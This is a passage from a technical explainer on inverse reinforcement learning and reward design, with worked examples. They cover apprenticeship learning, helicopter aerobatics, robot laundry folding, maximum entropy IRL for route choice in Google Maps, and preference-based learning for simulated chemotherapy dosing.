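The proof holds even if the expert behaves suboptimally, but it requires the apprentice to act in the same environment as the expert. In a different environment, the apprentice may be unable to match the expert's totals, or matching them may be a poor goal.

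### The projection algorithm

The apprentice still has to find a policy with the right feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm does this with the help of a model of the environment and any standard reinforcement learning method:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations. Call this point μ̄.
2. Set trial weights w = μ_E − μ̄, which reward whatever the expert collects more of. Stop if the length of w is at most ε.
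3. Find the best policy for the reward w · φ and compute its feature expectations μ.
4. Draw a line through μ̄ and μ, move μ̄ to the point on it closest to μ_E, and return to step 2.

The point μ̄ always describes a mixture of the policies found so far. To follow the mixture, an agent picks one policy at random before it starts and uses it until the end.

Take the robot vacuum cleaner again, and let its two features be the shares of the day it spends cleaning the hall and the kitchen. It has three policies: stay on the dock all day (0, 0), clean the hall all day (1, 0), or clean the kitchen all day (0, 1). A person steering it by remote control spends 60% of the day in the hall and 30% in the kitchen, and leaves it docked for the rest, so μ_E = (0.6, 0.3). Starting from the dock, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

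| Rounds completed | μ̄ | Distance to the expert | Next trial weights | Best policy for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.67 | (0.6, 0.3) | Hall |
| 1 | (0.6, 0) | 0.30 | (0, 0.3) | Kitchen |
| 2 | (0.47, 0.22) | 0.15 | (0.13, 0.08) | Hall |

After two rounds, the robot cleans the hall on 47% of days, cleans the kitchen on 22% and stays docked on 31%. By the inequality above, its return is within 0.15 of the person's for any allowed weights. More rounds would bring it closer. Abbeel and Ng also describe a final step that picks the best mixture of all the policies found. Here that mixture matches the person exactly, with 60% of days in the hall, 30% in the kitchen and 10% on the dock.

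The trial weights only direct the search towards what the mixture still lacks, so they are a poor guide to what the person wants. After the first round they give no reward for cleaning the hall, even though the person spent most of the day there, because the mixture already contains enough hall cleaning.

Abbeel and Ng proved two theorems about the method. With k features, the algorithm comes within ε of the expert's feature expectations after at most

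n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds. The other theorem concerns the number of demonstrations, since in practice one has to estimate μ_E by averaging over recorded trajectories. To ensure that the apprentice's return is at most ε below the expert's with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to record

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

trajectories. Neither formula contains the number of states, so a huge environment needs no more demonstrations than a small one if the features are the same. The guarantee is very cautious, though. With 10 features, a discount factor of 0.9, an allowed loss of 1 out of a maximum return of 10, and 95% confidence, it asks for about 12,000 demonstrations. If the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest error.

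### A large grid and a simulated highway

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on a 128 × 128 grid, in which 30% of moves went in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 square regions and gave a few of them random positive rewards. The features recorded which region the agent was in.

Three programs that copied the expert directly served as comparisons. One repeated the expert's action in any square where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned how often the expert chose each direction in each region. The apprentice came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the first program needed. The two regional programs never came that close, because one rule per region was too crude.

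The comparison favoured the apprentice because it used the transition function, which the copiers did not, and because its features divided the grid exactly as the true reward did. But the comparison still illustrates why inferring a reward can take less data than copying actions. Each of the grid's 16,384 squares may call for a different action, whereas 64 numbers describe the reward.

In the second experiment, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. The car went faster than the other traffic and could change lanes or leave the road. The features recorded its lane and its distance to the closest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, Abbeel and Ng looked at the policies and chose one for each style.

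| Style | Time in collision, teacher | Time in collision, apprentice | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.08 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.23 |
| Keep right, leave the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.11 |
| Drive beside the road, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.11 |
| Keep to the middle lane, ignore cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.01 |

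The last two teachers spent the same share of the time in collisions, but one aimed at other cars and the other ignored them. The weights learned from the first clearly reward collisions, while those learned from the second give them almost no reward. Abbeel and Ng found that the weights generally made intuitive sense, although their theory guarantees nothing about them.

### Doing better than the expert

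In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire point out that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee keeps the apprentice's performance close to the expert's, even when the expert performs poorly. They show that the apprentice can do better than the expert if the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad, even without knowing how much it matters.

They define the features so that more is always better. The weights are then non-negative, and they add up to 1. Their apprentice looks for the mixture of policies ψ that achieves

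max_ψ min_w w · (μ(ψ) − μ_E),

which is the largest advantage over the expert that it can guarantee whatever the weights are. For the vacuum cleaner, the answer is to clean the hall on 65% of days and the kitchen on 35%. This beats the person by 0.05 on both features, because the robot no longer spends a tenth of its time on the dock. If the person docked it because somebody was asleep, however, the extra cleaning would be a mistake. The method takes any behaviour that the features don't explain for a lapse.

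Syed and Schapire find the mixture by treating the problem as a game against an opponent who picks the weights. In each round, the program finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert. The number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k for the projection algorithm.

They tested both methods on a simulated highway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One teacher drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions per second. The projection algorithm matched this teacher's speed and collision rate, while the game-based apprentice drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. When another teacher drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, the game-based apprentice drove at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road.

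The apprentice drove the same way when it had no teacher, so its behavior came entirely from knowing which features were good. Watching the fast teacher made it drive more dangerously than watching nobody, because it had to allow for the possibility that only speed mattered. In that case, slowing down to avoid collisions would have left it worse off than its teacher.

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced the rounds with a single linear programme, whose unknowns are how often the apprentice takes each action in each state. This was up to about 100 times faster on grid worlds and produced one policy instead of a mixture, but it improved less on imperfect teachers. When the true weights were drawn at random, a fast, careless driver scored 8.25, while its apprentices scored 8.84 with the linear programme and 9.83 with the game method.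 Syed and colleagues suggest that when several policies beat the expert, the linear programme does not select well among them.

### Twenty-four penalties for a helicopter

A helicopter is a much harder test than a simulated car, partly because a bad policy can destroy it. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues worked with a competition-class model helicopter about 1.4 metres long. They learned how it responds to the controls from a few minutes of a pilot's flying, designed each controller in a simulator, and then used it to fly the helicopter.

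Their reward was a weighted sum of 24 penalties. Each was the square of a control input, a change in an input from one step to the next, an accumulated past error, or an error in position, speed, orientation or rotation. The team measured the errors against a target trajectory they had specified by hand. To set the weights, they recorded the pilot and ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

The algorithm's intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers only the finished result. The vacuum cleaner example suggests how intermediate weights can be unsafe, since its trial weights ignored the hall altogether after one round. Temporarily ignoring a room does no harm in a simulation, but a helicopter that temporarily ignores its height may crash.

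The team therefore kept the idea but set the weights by hand. They compared the controller's feature totals with the pilot's, raised or lowered the weights of the features that differed most, and repeated the process. They needed only a few rounds. This was still trial and error, but unlike the participants in Booth and colleagues' study, the engineers could use a recording to see which weights to change and in which direction.

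For the flip, in which the helicopter turns end over end in place, the researchers spent about an hour choosing reward weights until the controller could flip indefinitely in the simulator. With that controller, the real helicopter oscillated in a way it did not during the pilot's flips, so they increased the penalty for changing the control inputs, and the new controller worked. They used the same weights for sideways rolls.

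In a funnel, the helicopter flies sideways in a circle with its tail or nose pointing at the centre. The team's helicopter flew a circle with a 5-metre radius at 5.3 metres per second, tilted by about 30 degrees. Over twelve circuits with the tail pointing inwards, its typical error was 1.5 metres in position and 15 degrees in heading. Expert pilots can sustain a funnel for one or two circuits at most.

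This accuracy depended on having the right features as well as the right weights, so not all of it came from the pilot's example. Without the penalty on accumulated heading errors, a standard device in control engineering, the heading was off by 20 to 40 degrees and controllers often failed entirely.

### Inferring what the pilot meant to fly

The hand-specified target was a weakness of this system. It flew flips and rolls only at a novice's level, and it never managed the tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum with its tail towards the ground. Angle, thrust and movement affect each other so strongly in this manoeuvre that the team could not write down a trajectory the helicopter could follow.

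*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes a system that learns the target from the pilot instead. The pilot flies a manoeuvre about ten times, and the team keeps the best five or so attempts. Each attempt is flawed in different ways, so together they indicate what the pilot was trying to do.

Simply averaging the recordings would not work. The pilot reaches the top of a loop at a different moment in each flight, and the average of several flyable paths may be impossible to fly. The system instead treats each recording as a distorted copy of one intended trajectory z. At step j, a recording shows

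yⱼ = z_τ(j) + dⱼ + noise,

where τ(j) is the matching moment in the intended trajectory and dⱼ is a slow drift in position. The intended trajectory must also approximately obey the helicopter's dynamics. Starting with a rough guess of how the recordings line up, the program estimates the intended trajectory, uses it to line them up better, and repeats.

The aligned recordings also improve the model of the helicopter. The team's general model could be wrong about vertical acceleration by up to three times the acceleration due to gravity during violent manoeuvres. The program corrects the model wherever all the recordings deviate from it in the same way.

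This method assumes that the pilot's mistakes vary randomly around a single plan, so a mistake repeated in every flight would become part of the target. The team could partly guard against this by adding facts they already knew, for example that a flip should stay in one place and a loop should lie in a vertical plane.

Once the researchers had inferred the target, they needed only a reward that penalised departures from it, and they found that "a fairly wide range of reward functions" worked well. They think this was because the inferred target was very close to something the helicopter could fly. If a target is impossible to fly, the helicopter must depart from it, and the reward's weights determine whether the error is in position, speed or orientation. If the target is flyable, all the errors can be small at once and the weights hardly matter. The hard part of specifying the task was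 therefore finding the target rather than choosing the weights.

The helicopter flew the tic-toc on the first attempt with a learned target. During rolls, it strayed about 2.3 metres from its position, half as far as the earlier system. Some of this improvement may have come from better dynamics models. In its first complete airshow, its typical position error was 3.29 metres, and adding data from its own flights to the model reduced this to 1.75 metres. The pilot agreed that it flew better than his demonstrations. Stanford University's project page dates the first autonomous flips to November 2006 and the first airshow to a year later.

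The team also taught the helicopter to land with its engine off, which depends on using the rotor's remaining momentum to slow the descent. For the critical phase just above the ground, they took the pilot's best demonstration and slowed it down so it ended with no forward speed. All 25 landings were gentle and caused no damage.

A fixed target suits an airshow because the same path is right every time. Abbeel and Ng noted in 2004 that a fixed target would not work on a highway, where the traffic is different on every trip. A driver needs to know which errors matter more, so the reward weights still have to be found.

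### Learning to fold laundry

Much of robotics has since returned to copying. In behavioural cloning, a program learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw, without a reward or a model of the environment. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) describes this as simple and theoretically sound, but prone to small errors that compound over time. A policy that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has only a 13% chance of completing 200 steps without one. After a mistake, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are more likely.

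In *SARM* (2025), Chen, Yu and colleagues, including Abbeel, used a learned reward to make copying more selective. They had 200 hours of recordings of people steering a two-armed robot to fold T-shirts, some much more skilfully than others. They write that inverse reinforcement learning has been hard to apply to such long tasks because many rewards fit the same behaviour and the cameras don't show everything that matters. They therefore used a simpler reward that measures how far the task has progressed.

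Annotators marked the stages of the task, such as flattening and folding, in 700 recordings. Each stage counts toward progress by its average share of the total time. If picking up the shirt takes 10% of the time on average, flattening 50% and folding 30%, a robot halfway through folding is at 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.75, however long the flattening took. If progress were measured by elapsed time alone, the same flat shirt could score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. A network learned to estimate progress from video and the robot's joint positions. The robot then copied the demonstrations, giving most weight to moments that led to clear progress and none to moments that reduced it.

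| Training method | Folded from flat | Folded from crumpled |
|---|---|---|
| Copy all demonstrations | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Copy only those under two minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Weight by a weaker reward model | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Weight by SARM | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Each figure comes from only 12 attempts, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the gap between the first and last rows is too large to be chance. The weaker reward model did no better from flat than discarding slow demonstrations did, so the gain depended on how accurately the reward measured progress.

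Weighted copying still cannot teach the robot anything absent from the demonstrations. In *SARM2*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) let the robot practise. Their reward model estimates what fraction of the task remains, and it recognises 21 basic actions that recur across tasks, so it doesn't need new stage labels for each task. In a single round, people labelled about 100 of the robot's early attempts to adapt the model to the robot's mistakes. The robot then repeatedly tried the task, scored its attempts with the model and adjusted its policy.

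With plain copying, the robot folded a flat pair of shorts in 1 of 12 attempts, folded a crumpled pair in none of 12, and cleaned a whiteboard in 4 of 20. After three rounds of practice, it succeeded in 12 of 12, 8 of 12 and 18 of 20. When Chen and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a signal that recorded only success or failure, it succeeded in 7 of 12, 2 of 12 and 11 of 20. For the crumpled shorts, this was slightly worse than before practice began. They attribute this to the signal coming only at the end of each long attempt.

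A progress reward leaves out most of the trade-offs that Abbeel and Ng wanted to learn. It scores a folded shirt above a crumpled one, but does not specify how much extra time a neater fold is worth. It can also become unreliable as practice changes the robot's behaviour. To address this, *RoboLongR* (2026) looks for attempts that repeatedly score well but fail the task, and uses them to correct the reward.

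## Route choice in Google Maps learned from drivers

A navigation app has to plan a route between any two points, so it needs a reward for each road instead of a single target trajectory. Drivers often pass up the fastest route, so the obvious reward, a penalty for every minute of travel, doesn't fully capture their preferences. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) cites earlier research on 102 drivers, in which only 35% of 2,517 trips followed the route that a commercial route planner rated fastest.

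They also asked 21 students to choose between routes for familiar trips in six situations, such as rush hour, midnight or just after snow. On the trip the students knew best, their first choices were spread over seven routes, and no route was ever the first choice of more than eight students. The route that Google Maps recommended at the time was never the first choice of more than two students. Fifteen students changed route with the situation. Nine students disliked driving through unfamiliar areas, and eight liked it.

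### The least committed explanation

Feature matching, the method used for the helicopter flights, requires a model's routes to include as much of each feature as the driver's routes do. Ziebart and colleagues imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match the interstate mileage by avoiding interstates on every trip except one, on which it drives in circles for 136 miles.

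*Maximum entropy IRL*, which the same group introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), excludes such solutions. Among all the probability distributions over routes that match the drivers' features, it picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that favours particular routes no more than the data require. Let ζ be a route, f(ζ) its feature totals and f̃ the average totals of the recorded trips. The problem is to maximise

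−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1.

The standard way to solve it is to attach a multiplier to each constraint, θ for the features and μ for the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives −log P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + μ = 0, and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(θ · f(ζ)) over all routes. The multipliers θ act as reward weights, and θ · f(ζ) is the return of the route. This is the Boltzmann choice model with whole routes as the options and β = 1. Here it follows from a rule about how a modeller should handle missing information, so the derivation is no evidence that drivers really choose this way.

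To fit the weights, the program makes the recorded trips as probable as possible. The gradient of their average log probability is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

the observed features minus the expected ones. When each turn has a certain outcome, the problem has no false peaks, so following the gradient leads to the best weights. At that point the features match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

Suppose two roads lead to the same place, one in 20 minutes and the other in 25, and the reward function has a penalty of 0.1 per minute. The model then predicts that drivers take the faster road with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%, for an average trip of 21.9 minutes. If 90% of drivers actually take it, the observed average is 20.5 minutes. The predicted average is too high, so the program raises the penalty. It stops at 0.44 per minute, where the odds of taking the faster road are e^(0.44 × 5),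 or about nine to one, which matches the 90% observed.

If instead only 30% of drivers take the faster road because part of it is unpaved, a model that uses only travel time fits best with a reward of 0.17 for every extra minute, which implies that drivers prefer longer trips. If the model also has a feature for unpaved roads, and other trips have shown that each extra minute has a reward of −0.1, the fitted reward for the unpaved stretch is −1.35, equivalent to about 13 minutes of driving.

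A real network has too many routes to list, so the program computes the expected features in two passes. The backward pass starts at the destination and works outwards. For each road segment, it adds up exp(return) over all the routes from there to the destination, using the totals it has already found for neighbouring segments. These totals give the probability of each turn. The forward pass starts at the beginning of the trip and uses those probabilities to compute how often a driver is expected to use each segment.

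Some earlier methods applied the choice model separately at each junction, comparing turns by the best route that follows each. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. The junction model gives the third route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, and these probabilities change for the return trip. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

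This isn't always an improvement. If the two overlapping routes differ by only a block, most people would probably see them as one route, and 50% for the third is the better prediction. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, points out that transport researchers have long corrected for overlapping routes. It also shows that maximum entropy IRL on a road network uses the same equations as recursive logit, a model from transport economics, so the two fields share this problem.

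### Choices with uncertain outcomes

The formula for P(ζ) needs a change when chance affects where an action leads. Suppose the main road takes 20 minutes, and a shortcut over a railway takes 10 minutes if the gates are open and 80 if they are closed, with equal probability. At 0.1 per minute, the simplest extension of the formula multiplies exp(return) by the probability of each outcome:

- main road: e^(−2) = 0.135
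- shortcut, gates open: ½ × e^(−1) = 0.184
- shortcut, gates closed: ½ × e^(−8) = 0.0002

The model therefore predicts that 58% of drivers take the shortcut, even though it takes 45 minutes on average, and that almost all of them find the gates open. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that this model treats luck as something a driver can choose for a small penalty in log probability.

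*Maximum causal entropy IRL*, also Ziebart's work, counts only the unpredictability of the person's own choices, given what they know when they make them. This gives the kind of expert that Cao and colleagues analysed, who applies the Boltzmann choice model to each action, here with β = 1. The values come from

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)),

where E averages over the possible next states and the sum runs over the available actions. The shortcut now counts at its average time and attracts 8% of drivers. When every turn leads to a known road, the two versions of maximum entropy IRL agree. The taxi and Google Maps studies both model roads that way, so they could use the simpler one.

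### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They represented the roads around Pittsburgh as about 300,000 segments and described each route by 22 features: miles by road type, by speed level and by number of lanes, plus the number of turns of each kind. The program learned one set of weights for all drivers from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403.

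| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Junction-by-junction model | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning is a method for finding a reward that scores the recorded route higher than every alternative by a clear margin. It works poorly when no such reward exists, which is often the case when drivers are imperfect. The fastest-route baseline was crude because it estimated speed from road type and ignored traffic.

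*Navigate Like a Cabbie* added the time of day, traffic reports and a separate cost for each segment. The share of trips that were at least 90% matched rose to 61%, although part of that gain may have come from training on 80% of the trips instead of 20%. In a separate test, the program correctly predicted a driver's turn at the next junction in 91.0% of cases without the information on time and traffic and 93.2% with it.

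The researchers wanted to recommend routes, but wrote that the quality of a recommendation is hard to assess, so they evaluated predictions instead. They argued that the predictions could serve as recommendations because taxi drivers know the city well. The drivers had worked there for an average of 12.9 years, though one had started only a month before.

### From one city to the world

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied the same idea to a network of about 200 million road segments, with 110 million recorded trips for training and 10 million for testing. The features included predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type.

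Learning a reward suits route choice better than learning a policy because the same road rewards work for every destination, while a policy needs different turn probabilities for each one. According to Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, this speeds up the service because Google can compute and store the reward of every segment in advance, then use an ordinary graph search to find the best route for each request.

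Training takes the most computation because the program has to solve a planning problem each time it adjusts the reward. To make this manageable, the researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. They also compressed the road graph by merging each segment that has only one exit with the segment after it, and by splitting junctions with many exits into simpler ones. In a test, compression made training 2.7 times as fast and left accuracy almost unchanged.

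Better initial values also made maximum entropy IRL 16% faster with no loss of accuracy. The standard backward pass starts with information only at the destination and needs many rounds to spread it across the map. The researchers instead started it from the value of the best route from every segment, which Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, finds with little computation.

Their main new algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), also limits how far ahead the program considers every alternative. For each recorded trip, it works as follows:

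1. Use Dijkstra's algorithm to find the value V(s) of the best route to the destination from every segment s under the current reward.
2. Replace V(s) with log Σ exp(r(s, a) + V(s′)), where the sum runs over the possible turns a, and repeat this H times. The values now cover every choice over the next H turns and only the best route after that.
3. Convert these values into turn probabilities for the next H turns. After those, always follow the best route.
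4. From each segment of the recorded trip, forecast the rest of the journey twice, once letting the model choose the next turn and once using the turn the driver took.
5. Adjust the reward to favour the features of the forecast that used the driver's turn over those of the other.

RHIP reduces to maximum margin planning when H = 0, to the junction-by-junction model when H = 1, and to maximum entropy IRL when H is unlimited. RHIP with a horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. The researchers suggest that people may plan similarly, weighing nearby alternatives and approximating the rest.

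Limiting the horizon also prevents an infinite total, which can arise because maximum entropy IRL sums over infinitely many routes, including ones that go round in circles. If each extra segment doubled the number of possible routes, the total would be finite only if the reward per segment were below −0.69, the negative of the natural logarithm of 2. Training did become unstable when rewards came close to zero, and the researchers had to choose starting values and learning rates carefully.

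Other attempts to save time failed. Arnoldi iteration, a different method for computing the values, was too inaccurate far from the destination, where the values become extremely small. Solving the forward pass directly helped only on graphs of up to about 10,000 nodes. The researchers also rejected the simpler idea of re-ranking the five or so routes that Google Maps already offers, because the driver's route was often not among them.

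### How often the model matched the driver

The main measure was the share of trips on which the model's best route matched the driver's exactly. The baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the match rate rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a reported relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers, the reported gain was 24.1%. The paper had no worldwide data for two-wheelers and tested them only in nine cities, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham, though Barnes describes both gains as global. The paper did not cover walking or cycling.

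An exact match is a strict test because the average drive had about 100 segments and one wrong segment counts as failure. The worldwide result improved only from 69.1% to 72.1% on a more lenient measure, the overlap between the two routes.

The results from the nine cities help to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the reward model:

| Method | Driving, exact matches | Two-wheelers, exact matches |
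|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| RHIP, weighted sum of features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| RHIP, neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| RHIP, separate term for every segment | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| RHIP, neural network and separate terms | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| Maximum entropy IRL, same reward model as above | 50.1% | 54.9% |

The hand-tuned penalties helped with cars but not with two-wheelers. Most of the improvement came from learning the reward and giving each segment its own term, which took 360 million parameters. RHIP has a clearer advantage in speed than in accuracy, which was only about 0.2 percentage points above that of the next-best algorithm for each mode. The paper calls these accuracy differences statistically significant, but the p-values were 0.051 and 0.122, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

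The separate terms often corrected mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private property because of a gate that is almost never closed, so the baseline sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The model learned from drivers' trips to favour the gated road. In Spokane, it learned to avoid a road that the map wrongly listed as drivable. These corrections improve the routes, but the learned reward therefore mixes people's preferences with facts about the roads. The regional models did worse outside their own regions. The researchers attribute this to local preferences, but some of the drop could come from regional differences in how the map describes roads.

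### Drivers who already follow the app

A match means that the model chose the route a driver took, but the driver may have followed a habit or not known about a better road. The paper acknowledges that, even after careful filtering, the model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want. Matching drivers also leaves out other people the route affects, such as those who live on a street that drivers use to avoid traffic lights.

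The trips also came from people using the app's navigation mode, so Google Maps was already suggesting a route. In the two-road example, suppose drivers would choose the faster road 62% of the time without a suggestion, which corresponds to a penalty of 0.1 per minute. If the app suggests the faster road and half the drivers always follow it, 81% will take that road. Maximum entropy IRL would then infer a penalty of 0.29 per minute, almost three times the true value. An app that planned routes with this penalty would send people on unpleasant roads to save a few minutes, and the drivers who followed its suggestions would seem to confirm the estimate.

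Nobody has published an estimate of how large this effect is in Google's data. Drivers who follow the app may also raise the baseline's match rate, so the effect doesn't necessarily inflate the model's gain over the baseline. But some of the model's success could come from learning to imitate the app's suggestions, which may differ from the baseline's routes.

A better test would give some users the new routes and others the old ones, especially if it measured whether people were satisfied and not only whether they followed the route. Barnes writes that the model provided "intuitive wins" in live experiments of this kind but gives no figures. The paper states that Google applied the final policy at large scale in Google Maps, but not what share of routes it affected.

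A later method, presented in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022), lets the rewards depend on the context of the trip. Tran and colleagues report that it can predict routes to destinations that were not in its training data. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) notes that most learned models of route choice still do not estimate how undesirable each road seems to the driver.

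More flexible rewards can also fit more of the behavior that has causes other than preference. Tran and colleagues consider a commuter who avoids a toll road. The commuter may dislike the price, have to drop a child at school or lack information about the road. Other drivers may have caused congestion, or the GPS record may have a gap. A sufficiently flexible reward can fit the detour whichever explanation is true, but the explanations imply different responses if the city abolishes the toll. Comparing the model's predictions with what drivers do after such a change would help distinguish them, but Tran and colleagues found little evidence of this kind.

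## Cancer treatment ranked by comparisons instead of scores

In cancer treatment, the designer has to weigh tumour size, the harm done by chemotherapy and the patient's risk of death against one another. In *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) trained an agent to choose doses without giving any of these a score. Their method needs only a rule for which of two courses of treatment went better, and it works even if the rule gives no answer for some pairs.

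### Sixty points for a death

The task comes from Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009), who simulated patients receiving chemotherapy once a month for six months. Two numbers describe each patient: the size of the tumour, Y, and the toxicity, X, which measures how unwell the patient is. Each month the agent picks a dose D between 0 and 1, and the two numbers change as follows:

change in Y = 0.15 · max(X, X₀) − 1.2(D − 0.5)

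change in X = 0.1 · max(Y, Y₀) + 1.2(D − 0.5)

X₀ and Y₀ are the values at the start of treatment. A tumour that shrinks to 0 never returns. The risk of death rises with X + Y.

Suppose a patient has a tumour size of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5. After a month on the full dose, the tumour size is 0.98 and the toxicity is 1.25. After a month on a dose of 0.1, they are 2.06 and 0.17. The sum is the same in both cases, and so is the chance of dying that month, about 16%. The dose affects survival in later months, because if high doses eliminate the tumour, the agent can then lower the dose and let the patient recover.

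To train an agent, Zhao and colleagues had to turn all this into points:

- −60 if the patient dies;
- 15 if the tumour disappears, 5 if it shrinks by at least 0.5, and −5 if it grows by at least 0.5;
- 5 if toxicity falls by at least 0.5, and −5 if it rises by at least 0.5.

They chose a large penalty for death because survival is the main outcome in most late-stage trials, but they did not explain why it should be 60. If we ignore toxicity and later months, the indifference-point calculation from the driving case shows that a month without change is worth the same under this reward as a gamble with an 80% chance of a cure and a 20% chance of death. If the penalty were 600, the two would be equal at a 2.4% chance of death.

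The trained agent did well by the simulator's standards. After six months, its patients had a lower sum of tumour size and toxicity than patients on any of ten fixed doses, and a better chance of survival. One patient received doses of 1.00, 0.74 and 1.00, which eliminated the tumour in the third month, and the agent then quickly cut the dose to 0. But Zhao and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how other point values would change the treatment. (Fürnkranz and colleagues cite them as having noticed a strong influence, which goes further than what they wrote.)

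Designers still write such rewards by hand. In *Optimal Fractionation Scheduling for Radiotherapy Treatments with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent picks a daily radiation dose for a simulated tumour and receives

(c − 5h)/100,000 − d/400,

where c is the number of cancer cells killed, h the number of healthy cells killed and d the dose in grays. One dead healthy cell therefore cancels out five dead cancer cells, and each additional gray has to kill at least 250 more cancer cells to be worthwhile. The paper reuses this formula from earlier work.

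### Learning doses from wins and losses

Fürnkranz and colleagues kept the simulated patients and replaced the points with three rules for comparing two courses of treatment:

1. If the patient survives one course and dies in the other, the first is better.
2. If the patient dies in both, the courses are incomparable.
3. If the patient survives both, one course is better if its highest toxicity over the six months and its final tumour size are both at least as low as the other's, and one of them is lower. If each course is better on one measure, they are incomparable.

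The rules do not set a trade-off between toxicity and tumour size. A course with a peak toxicity of 1.2 and a final tumour size of 0.4 beats one with 1.5 and 0.6, but it neither beats nor loses to one with 0.8 and 1.0.

The agent could choose between doses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. It learned by policy iteration, which repeatedly tests the current policy and improves it:

1. Start with a policy that picks doses at random.
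2. Take a sample of patients in different states. (The training set had 1,000 simulated patients.)
3. For each patient and each pair of doses, simulate ten pairs of treatment courses. The two courses in a pair start with different doses and then follow the current policy.
4. Apply the rules to each pair of courses. If one dose wins significantly more often than the other, record that it is better for a patient in that state.
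5. For each pair of doses, use these records to fit a simple statistical model that predicts which of the two is better for a given patient. The models vote, and the new policy gives the dose with the most votes.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the new policy until it hardly changes, or for at most ten rounds.

The significance test in step 4 reduces the chance of preferring a dose because of luck. If all ten pairs have a winner, a dose needs eight or nine wins to pass, depending on the version of the test.

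Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the learned policy on 200 new simulated patients, against the four fixed doses and a policy that picked every dose at random. No policy beat another on both average toxicity and average tumour size. However, giving different patients different fixed doses, in the right proportions, could have beaten the random policy on both measures, but not the learned policy. The learned policy also had the lowest death rate, by a statistically significant margin.

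They did not test it against an agent trained on the earlier points, so the experiment shows that comparisons are enough to learn good doses, but not that they lead to better doses than points do. A program, rather than doctors or patients, judged the simulator's output using the three rules. Later research has also mostly stayed in simulation. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care*, a review, describes reinforcement learning for chemotherapy dosing as something researchers are exploring in simulated patients.

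Even where numerical rewards exist, comparisons let policy iteration learn from more of the sampled states. An earlier version learned from a state only if one action was clearly better than all the others, while the comparison method needs a clear difference between only two actions. With nine actions available for balancing a pendulum, the earlier version could use 27% of the sampled states and the comparison method could use 78%.

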